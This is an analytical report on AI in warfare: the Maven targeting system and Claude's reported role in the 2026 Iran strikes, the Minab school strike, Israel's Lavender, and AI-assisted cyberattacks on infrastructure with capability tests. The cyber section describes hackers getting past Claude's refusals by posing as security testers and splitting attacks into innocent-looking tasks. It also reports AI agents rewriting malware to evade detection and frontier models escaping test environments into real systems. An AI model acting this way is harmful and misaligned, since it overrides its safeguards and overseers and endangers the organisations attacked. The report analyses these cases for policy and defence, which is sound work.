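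Computer-vision models then search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are supposed to confirm or correct these labels. Once a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks nearby aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one and orders the strike from the same screen, then watches the result through drones or satellites. Fixed sites such as bases can enter Maven directly from existing intelligence databases, so the computer-vision models may never process images of them.

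Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, form a layer on top. Officers can question them in ordinary English, have them summarise documents, and ask them for possible courses of action or for patterns among thousands of detections. When the Iran war began, the only such model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it just hours before the first strikes, but removing it would have taken months, according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

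Accounts differ on what Claude did in Iran. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says commanders can use the combined system to list targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. The New York Times account best fits the CSIS description. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because ranking a long list affects what gets hit first even if the model adds nothing to the list.

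### What the figures on speed measure

The best-known figure for Maven's effect on staffing comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) credits the figure to a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of CSET. It also says that Maven cut targeting time by a factor of 100, but that seems to mistake a hundredfold reduction in staff for a reduction in time.

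No one was shooting at the 20 people or seriously trying to deceive them. The comparison may also be uneven, because the count of 2,000 includes support staff, while the count of 20 excludes the engineers who maintain Maven and the agencies that supply its data. Matching the larger cell's output also doesn't mean the smaller cell was as accurate.

The second figure comes from the war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites press reports for this number and a Central Command fact sheet for a later total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But the number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles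 are within range, which has nothing to do with AI.

Maven also did not find all those targets that day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command maintains target lists that American analysts have built up over decades. For a site already on such a list, the software mainly speeds up ranking it and assigning a weapon. After the first day, American forces struck an average of about 320 targets a day, less than a third of the opening rate. This drop is consistent with planners having prepared the first wave in advance, but tired crews and a shrinking supply of easy targets could also explain it.

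A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If a cell of 20 people had checked the list during those 24 hours without sleeping, one person could have spent about 29 minutes on each target. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because the Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed the list or how long before the war they did so.

None of these numbers measures success. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July he was telling the White House that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, and that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had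 "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Faster targeting was of little further use once few designated targets remained. AI may have been more valuable for getting threat intelligence to aircrews, a less famous application. An Air Force general credits it with cutting the time this takes from 20 or 30 minutes to a few seconds.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor's final count is 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. This breakdown comes from *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) by Crust News, a partisan site that relays other outlets' reporting. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev,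 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave higher totals. Of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count, 73 were boys, although many reports call it a girls' school.

Trump at first blamed Iran. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have those missiles. In May Cooper acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. By mid-September the administration had not directly accepted blame (The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026)).

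The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound that it had once been part of. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Washington Post analysis of satellite images found separate entrances to the school by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. American databases continued to list the site as military. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest account of what went wrong, a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who planned the strike never saw this record, which is the best-documented of the "ignored warnings" described in some press accounts, but they could also have found the school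 on Google Maps.

Early accounts suggested that AI was not to blame. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources agreed and said the military used AI mainly for unknown or moving targets. They added that software for comparing satellite images might have detected the new walls if anyone had asked for a check. Six months later, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or contradictory records. It is unclear why the staff expected this. The site was entered into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day, when the pace left less time for confirmation.

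These accounts can be reconciled. The record had been wrong for years before anyone entered it into Maven, and some officers then took the lack of an alert to mean that the record was correct. Kahn and colleagues call this form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, an error of omission. However, the evidence that it happened at Minab comes from anonymous officials, and a headquarters has an incentive to blame software.

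Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Since the strike, it has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check, which some officers had assumed already existed, was feasible, though adding it isn't an admission of fault.

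The case for blaming the Pentagon does not depend on what Maven did. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. By 2026 the Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no member of any team reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Central Command seems to have had little reason to expect a database to make up for these cuts while it sped up its targeting.

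In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and called the American failure to verify the target reckless, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That detail is missing from the accounts of an outdated database, though both could be true. If the mission is right, someone had been looking into the site recently, which makes the failure to check a recent picture of it even harder to excuse. The State Department said that it did not consider the report credible.

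As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (O'Connor). It opened the formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public (2026)). Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told reporters that the delay since then reflected failures going back years (Egypt Independent). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the nearly finished report until after the November 3 elections.

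### Lavender and Gospel

Israel used AI to select targets on a large scale in the war that followed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said that the army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 in one day. Another system, Lavender, looks for residents whose behaviour resembles that of known militants, using signs such as membership of the same chat groups or frequent changes of phone, and gives each person a score.

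In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the AI system Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system right about 90 percent of the time, and then let staff adopt its lists without examining the underlying data. If the sample's error rate held for the full list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said that, early in the war, the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

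The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues partly support the army's account. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they write that the first reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They read the army's use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Their claim appears in one footnote of a paper on another subject, whereas the officers' testimony is anonymous but first-hand. The correction also concerns who was responsible more than what happened. A commander who accepts 90 percent confidence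 accepts that about one in ten people on the list will be there by mistake, however long an analyst spends on the review.

A threshold like that is disturbing in a great-power war because commanders can lower it overnight, without anyone changing the software, and a rival would have no way of knowing. Even afterwards, outsiders can rarely trace a death to a particular recommendation. Marijan reports in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that it took until 2026 for investigators to name the first known victim of an air strike in which a military had officially acknowledged using AI assistance. He was Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died in an American strike in Iraq in 2024.

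### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Two older cases show why simply telling officers to trust machines less would be a mistake. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. The Navy's inquiry found that the recorded data showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew had reported a fighter descending towards them.

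Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which a crew under extreme stress rejected a correct output in favour of its own wrong judgement. The label fits only partly, because some of the sailors may have misread the system rather than distrusted it. The Aegis display gave altitude as a number and did not show whether it was rising or falling.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. The crew had little time to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust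 it. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a war with some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Even a very rare error was therefore likely to occur.

In each of these cases, a person could have prevented the disaster. If the Navy had learned from 1988 to trust its computers more, it would have been worse prepared for 2003. The failure at Minab was different because the software passed on an old human mistake rather than making a new one. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks a decision afterwards, whoever made it. Such checks make sense in a long air campaign, but they are less useful when the first mistaken strike may start a war.

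### Against an equal

Israel and the United States controlled the air over their targets. Their drones could watch a suspect building for hours, and data could travel to a headquarters and back without serious interference. China or Russia would jam those links, interfere with satellites, and attack the headquarters and data centres that combine the information. A system that gets its speed from combining 179 sources could lose much of that speed as sources are cut off.

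Maven is also weak at identifying objects. It identified them correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. The models have probably improved since then, but a Ukrainian interviewed for the same article says that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because both armies camouflage them. Such weaknesses mattered less in Iran because many of the targets were buildings. In a war over Taiwan, many of the important targets would be moving ships and missile launchers.

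Small losses at each step also multiply. A strike on a mobile launcher might require the software to spot it, an analyst to identify it, the network to deliver the data, an officer to decide in time, and the missile to hit. If each step works 95 percent of the time, the strike succeeds 77 percent of the time. If jamming and decoys reduce each step to 70 percent, it succeeds only 17 percent of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a commander can try again, but a system with an excellent record in Iran could still perform badly in the Pacific even if no single step failed completely.

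Having fewer staff could then become a liability. If 20 people do the work of 2,000 and the software fails, the army no longer has the other 1,980 to take over. Officers who have worked from a single screen for years would have to go back to the eight or nine separate systems it replaced, assuming the Pentagon still maintained them.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's records on Chinese bases may be more up to date than its faulty record on Minab. The New York Times reported that the agency had long given Iran's navy less attention than China and North Korea. Accuracy would also matter more, because China could respond to a mistake in ways that Iran could not. If the agency's database still listed a Chinese missile base as conventional after China had moved nuclear missiles there, planners working through a thousand targets a day might approve it as readily as they approved the school. Chinese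 leaders would then have to decide within minutes whether the United States had begun to attack their nuclear forces.

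## Attacks on critical infrastructure in incident reports and capability tests

If Chinese leaders believed that an American strike had hit their nuclear forces, they could respond with cyberattacks on American infrastructure rather than missiles. American intelligence agencies say that Chinese hackers already have access to the networks of American power, water and transport companies. It is much less clear how much damage the hackers could do with that access. The evidence comes from past attacks, AI companies that caught hackers using their models, and tests in which models attack simulated networks.

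Hackers may break into a network to steal information (espionage), to keep a way in for later (pre-positioning), or to stop or damage something (disruption). The break-in can look the same in every case, so an engineer who finds an intruder has to guess the purpose from what the intruder looked at. A Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon, which American officials exposed in 2024, got into telephone companies and collected call records, which are useful to a spy. The layout of a town's pumping station, by contrast, is useful mainly to someone who wants to be able to stop the pumps.

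This ambiguity makes restraint hard to negotiate. In *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) points out that governments can rarely verify each other's promises about secret operations. Some intrusions are also partly defensive, because they reveal what a rival is planning.

### Why damage is harder than access

Most intruders get into office computers, which handle email, invoices and staff records. Valves, breakers and turbines are controlled by operational technology, the controllers and sensors that connect software to machinery. Companies try to keep this technology separate from the office computers. No two plants are quite alike, so an attacker who has learned one substation may also have to start again at the next.

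An attacker who reaches the controls can shut equipment off, but a crew can usually turn it back on by hand. To do lasting damage, the attacker must force a machine beyond its limits despite safety devices, some of which contain no software, and operators who may notice that something is wrong. Such damage could be serious, because a large transformer can take more than a year to replace.

The best-known successful attack is Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2009. Withers notes that Stuxnet took years of intelligence collection and custom engineering. Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium.

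### The record of disruption

The table lists prominent attacks on civilian infrastructure that governments or investigators have linked to a great power or its supporters.

| Date | Target and suspected attacker | Measured effect | Known part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Ukrainian power distributors (Russia) | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | None |
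| December 2016 | Substation near Kyiv (Russia) | About a fifth of the city's power lost for an hour | None |
| June 2017 | Ukrainian businesses, in the NotPetya attack (Russia) | More than $10 billion in damage worldwide | None |
| February 2022 | Viasat satellite network (Russia) | Tens of thousands of modems disabled across Europe | None |
| December 2023 | Kyivstar, a Ukrainian phone company (Russia) | About 24 million customers cut off, many for days | None |
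| April 2025 | Norwegian dam (pro-Russian hackers) | One valve open for four hours, no damage | None |
| December 2025 | Polish wind, solar and heating plants (Russia) | Control equipment damaged at about 30 sites, no power cut | Possibly some of the code |
| January 2026 | Power grid in Caracas, Venezuela (United States) | Most residents without power for minutes, some for up to 36 hours | None |

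The Ukrainian power cuts are famous because they were the first of their kind, but they were short. In 2015 crews drove to the substations and restored the power by hand. The average American customer loses several hours of electricity a year, mostly to storms. The Ukrainian cuts were alarming because they were deliberate. The 2016 attack may have been more ambitious. Three years later, the security company Dragos concluded that the hackers had also tried, unsuccessfully, to disable protective equipment, apparently so that restoring the power would cause lasting damage.

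The attack on the satellite company Viasat is the clearest case of a cyberattack timed to support an invasion. Russian hackers disabled the company's modems about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian official, at first called this a huge loss of communications, but said months later that the army had relied mainly on other links. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of some 5,800 German wind turbines, which kept generating electricity.

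The Kyivstar attack had a much larger effect on civilians. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been in the company's systems since at least May 2023, seven months before they destroyed thousands of its virtual servers. Phone service returned over the following days because Kyivstar could rebuild the software.

The Norwegian case shows how easily such incidents are exaggerated. SANS, a security training company, wrote that hackers seized control of a dam and "opened its floodgates". The hackers opened only one valve, which released about 500 litres a second for four hours, enough to fill three Olympic swimming pools. The riverbed could have carried about forty times that flow. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers and thought they mainly wanted to frighten people.

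The attack on Poland was more serious, although nobody lost power or heat. It took place in the middle of winter, and one of the targets was a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. The hackers also damaged control equipment at some of the wind and solar farms so badly that the operators lost remote contact with it. Polish investigators suspected that a language model had written part of a data-wiping program the hackers used against a manufacturer the same day. If they were right, AI saved a programmer some time, but the attack would probably have gone much the same way without it.

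The Caracas blackout happened during the American raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. President Trump attributed it to "a certain expertise" of the United States, and American officials later told the New York Times that it was a cyberattack. The blackout lasted about as long as such a raid requires. The target was a weak grid in a country that could not retaliate, so the case is better evidence of American willingness to carry out such attacks than of what would happen in a war with China.

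### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group it called Volt Typhoon had broken into infrastructure companies in the United States, including on Guam. In February 2024 American cybersecurity and intelligence agencies said that the group had compromised communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing for disruptive attacks "in the event of a major crisis or conflict with the United States".

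The agencies inferred this purpose because many of the victims held little that a spy would want, and because the hackers worked on getting closer to operational technology. The hackers mostly used tools already installed on the victims' machines, which left few traces, so the agencies cannot know how many intrusions they missed. The FBI removed the group's software from hundreds of small American routers that the group used to disguise its traffic, but the hackers can easily replace those routers with others.

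No agency has reported that Volt Typhoon disrupted anything. The evidence supports the view that the hackers can break into systems and keep their access, and it strongly suggests that they intend to cause disruption. It does not show that they could shut down a port when ordered to. After years of hidden access, some of the machines they broke into will have been scrapped.

China denies responsibility for the Volt Typhoon intrusions. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published a series of papers in which it called Volt Typhoon an American invention and blamed the activity on a criminal gang. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025, based only on American accounts, that a Chinese official had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took the remarks as a warning about Taiwan.

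China makes similar accusations. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the standard time that Chinese banks, power companies and communications networks depend on. The NSA did not confirm or deny the accusation. It is at least consistent with American doctrine, since Withers reports that US Cyber Command has aimed since 2018 to keep a persistent presence inside its adversaries' networks. Both governments probably have some access to the other's infrastructure, and neither can be sure how much access the other has.

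### Intrusions that AI models carried out

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude is trained to refuse such requests, so the hackers claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

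Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It scouted networks, found weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes, or about 4 percent of the total time. The 80 to 90 percent estimate therefore depends on how one measures work, since choosing a target takes little time but matters more than the steps that follow.

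The model's output also included passwords that did not work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check all of it. Such errors would be a much bigger problem before an invasion, when a general had to know which substations the hackers could really switch off, than in espionage, where hackers can simply try again.

Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender objected that Anthropic had made bold claims without publishing evidence that others could check. Dan Tentler, another security specialist, did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than honest researchers do. The hackers also used mostly standard, freely available tools, and Anthropic, which sells AI for cyber defence, has some interest in making the threat sound alarming. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, nevertheless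 describes the campaign as the first publicly documented one in which a state used a leading model as a core operator.

Later disclosures make the basic claim easier to believe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists technical traces that other defenders can look for in several of them. One group's methods and targets matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. The group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took mail from at least eight. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Detection used to force attackers to spend weeks building new tools, so this removes much of its benefit.

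The same group stole the contents of mailboxes at two or more makers of drone components, and also took the development kit for a drone's vision system. The war in Ukraine has made such systems valuable, and copying one costs less than developing it.

Another group, Chinese-speaking and probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. It took student records from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' details from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its agents also searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security equipment, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not attribute it to the Chinese government. The operators directed their hands-on efforts at victims inside China, which would be odd for a state agency.

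None of these groups set out to disrupt infrastructure. In the closest thing to a physical effect in the 2026 disclosures, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the electric car chargers in its customers' homes. The operations did not use Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so they show what hackers could do with weaker ones.

Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. A careful military hacking unit would run a model on its own computers, where no American company could monitor it, and Chinese developers release open-weight models, free to download, that are good enough for much of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that open-weight models trailed the leading ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and by less in a later comparison. AISI cautions that the gap may have widened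 after the large advances of 2026.

### Tests of what models can do

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On shorter puzzles that test one skill at a time, the model solved 73 percent of the expert-level tasks. No model could solve any of these a year earlier.

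AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. AISI also estimated the length of tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and both new models then exceeded that trend so clearly that the test could no longer measure them properly.

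**Industrial controls.** AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", includes simulated operational technology of a kind The Decoder describes as common in power plants and factories. Mythos Preview failed the range in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

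An attacker could not count on repeating this result in a live plant. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, and the test range had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time will fail more than twice, on average, before its first success, and each failure in a working power station might prompt an engineer to investigate. The range also had no turbines, so the test could not show whether software commands would cause lasting damage.

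Exercises with people come closer to real conditions in that respect. According to SANS, more than 4,000 experts from 41 countries helped defend simulated national infrastructure that included real industrial equipment during Locked Shields, held in Estonia in April 2026. But such an exercise measures how well teams of people cope, and it cannot be run a hundred times to measure how often a given model succeeds.

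AISI then built Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated company network and its hardest range so far. Experts had reviewed the network's security, and nobody had planted a route through it for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it.

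Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A perfect score would have been unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78 percent. But all 12 runs were against the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do against a different one.

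Thesis9 lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping hackers, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The lack of safeguards matters least for a great power, which can build its own model without any. The lack of a security team matters more, because the hackers in the Kyivstar and Volt Typhoon cases had to stay unnoticed for months. A model that takes over a network in five hours may be far too easy to detect for that kind of operation.

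Tests on real products avoid some of these problems. Irregular's FrontierCyber sets models to work on actual software and hardware in which nobody has planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the two models is large at every level except elite. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better as the tasks got harder. The difficulty labels evidently do not match what is difficult for a machine. This is also a reason not to read too much into the zero at the elite level. The attacks that would matter most in a war, on unfamiliar and well-guarded equipment, probably resemble the elite tasks most closely.

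The developers' own results are similar. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 and the related Fable 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the level that OpenAI calls "Critical" in cybersecurity, and it scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A perfect score means the test is no longer useful for comparing the best models.

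Sceptics suspected earlier in the year that the developers were exaggerating their models' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) sets out one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests but was released with much less alarm. That is a fair point about publicity but a poor argument that the capabilities are unreal, since two companies reaching the same level makes a fluke less likely, and December's models are well beyond both.

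Some evidence is also unplanned. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of the test environment and into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of them used basic methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords, so the episodes are at least as much evidence of weak ordinary security as of the models' skill.

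### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Attackers have long had the easier job because they need only one way in, while defenders have to guard every one. Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders more. Software can monitor a whole network day and night and respond at the speed of an automated attack. Defenders can also share tools and data openly, which attackers working in secret cannot. But Withers gives three reasons this might change.

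The price of the Zero Energy run weakens the argument that cost favors attackers. The argument is sensible, since the best models are expensive to run and do better the longer they run. A defender has to pay to run them on every system it owns, whereas an attacker can spend the same money on a few promising targets. But the United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and testing each of them once a week at $50 per test would cost $130 million a year. Even if real networks cost twenty times as much to test, the total would be $2.6 billion a year, which the government could afford, given that it plans to spend tens of billions on drones. Fixing the problems would cost far more than the tests.

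**Automation.** If AI could run an attack from beginning to end, a government would not have to start preparing months ahead. An AI system inside a network might also need no instructions from outside. Defenders would then lose one of their best clues, because they often catch hackers by spotting messages between an intruder's software and its operators. Withers worries that two such systems could attack and counterattack faster than diplomats could intervene.

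**Reliability.** AI systems make mistakes, and Withers expects these mistakes to hurt defenders more than attackers. A hacker loses little if an agent crashes a server, but a water company whose defensive agent shuts off the pumps by mistake causes the outage the hacker wanted. This argument is convincing for criminals and spies, but a state preparing for war has to worry more about mistakes. It might want to black out a port without cutting power to hospitals, and attacks can spread beyond their targets. NotPetya began as an attack on Ukraine and spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

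Burdette and colleagues at RAND, who treat cyber offence against defence as one of four competitions, are more hopeful about the long run. They expect AI to improve software, leaving attackers fewer flaws to exploit. Withers doubts this because complex programs seem to contain an almost endless supply of flaws.

The disagreement is largely about how many flaws there are. If a program has 1,000 flaws that an attacker could use and defenders fix 900, an attacker who had collected ten at random would have, on average, one that still worked. If the program has 100,000, fixing 900 leaves the attacker with nearly all ten. Nobody knows which case better describes the software that runs a power grid. One way to find out is to track how many flaws better models find each month in the same well-studied programs. If the number starts to fall, RAND's researchers are probably right.

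The number of software vulnerabilities being fixed is rising. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Horne as saying that AI can exploit weaknesses "that have been tolerated for far too long", though it has not invented new kinds of attack.

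### The dangerous transition

Even if defenders win in the end, the next few years could be worse than the present, because finding a flaw is now much quicker than fixing it everywhere. Suppose people discover 10 serious flaws a month in the equipment a utility uses, and the utility takes six months to install each fix. It will then have 60 publicly known, unfixed flaws at any time. If AI raises the rate of discovery to 100 a month, that number rises to 600. To get back to 60, the utility would have to install every fix within about 18 days. A plant that runs day and night and stops for maintenance once a year will not manage that, though software companies may.

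Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, makes a related argument in Martin's September article, citing security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. AI helps with technical problems, but it cannot persuade a board to pay for new equipment or a regulator to approve a shutdown.

NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Kauffman's *CISA executive warns OT sector* reports that Nick Andersen of CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, told operators of industrial systems to expect more and faster attacks. Both agencies see secret intelligence, but they may also overstate the threat, because part of their job is to get companies to spend more on security and they face little blame for warning too much.

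The predicted wave of attacks has not come so far. Both of Martin's articles report no rise in observed attacks to match the record number of fixes. Perhaps the best models are still too closely guarded for most hackers to use. Criminals may also be making enough money with old methods, and states may be collecting access they don't yet want to use. If states are doing this, a year with few attacks would be very weak evidence about the danger in a crisis. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals, which would fit a build-up of unused access.

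Repairs could tempt a rival to attack before it loses its access. A large programme of fixes could remove in a few months the access to a grid that hackers had built up over years. This resembles the preventive motive in Fearon's model, on a smaller scale. In a crisis that had already begun, officers who expected to lose their access by the end of the month might press their leaders to use it, though losing access to a water company would be a very poor reason to start a war.

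### Cyberattacks and the outcome of wars

No cyberattack has decided a war. Before 2022 many experts expected Russia to open its invasion of Ukraine with a crippling digital offensive, but Withers describes the effect of its cyberattacks as relatively modest. The main explanation is that a sophisticated attack can take months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour, so planners have to guess early which targets will matter when the attack begins. Russia later did far more damage to Ukraine's power system with missiles and drones, and the Ukrainians kept fighting, which is evidence against the idea that power cuts can frighten a population into surrender.

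AI could shorten the time needed to prepare an attack. If an operation takes 2,000 hours of work, ten people need five weeks to prepare it. If a model did 85 percent of that work, as Anthropic estimated for the Chinese campaign, the same ten people would need less than a week. They could then choose targets after a crisis had begun, or prepare more than six operations in the time that one used to take. However, the estimate comes from espionage, and damaging unfamiliar machinery may be harder to automate.

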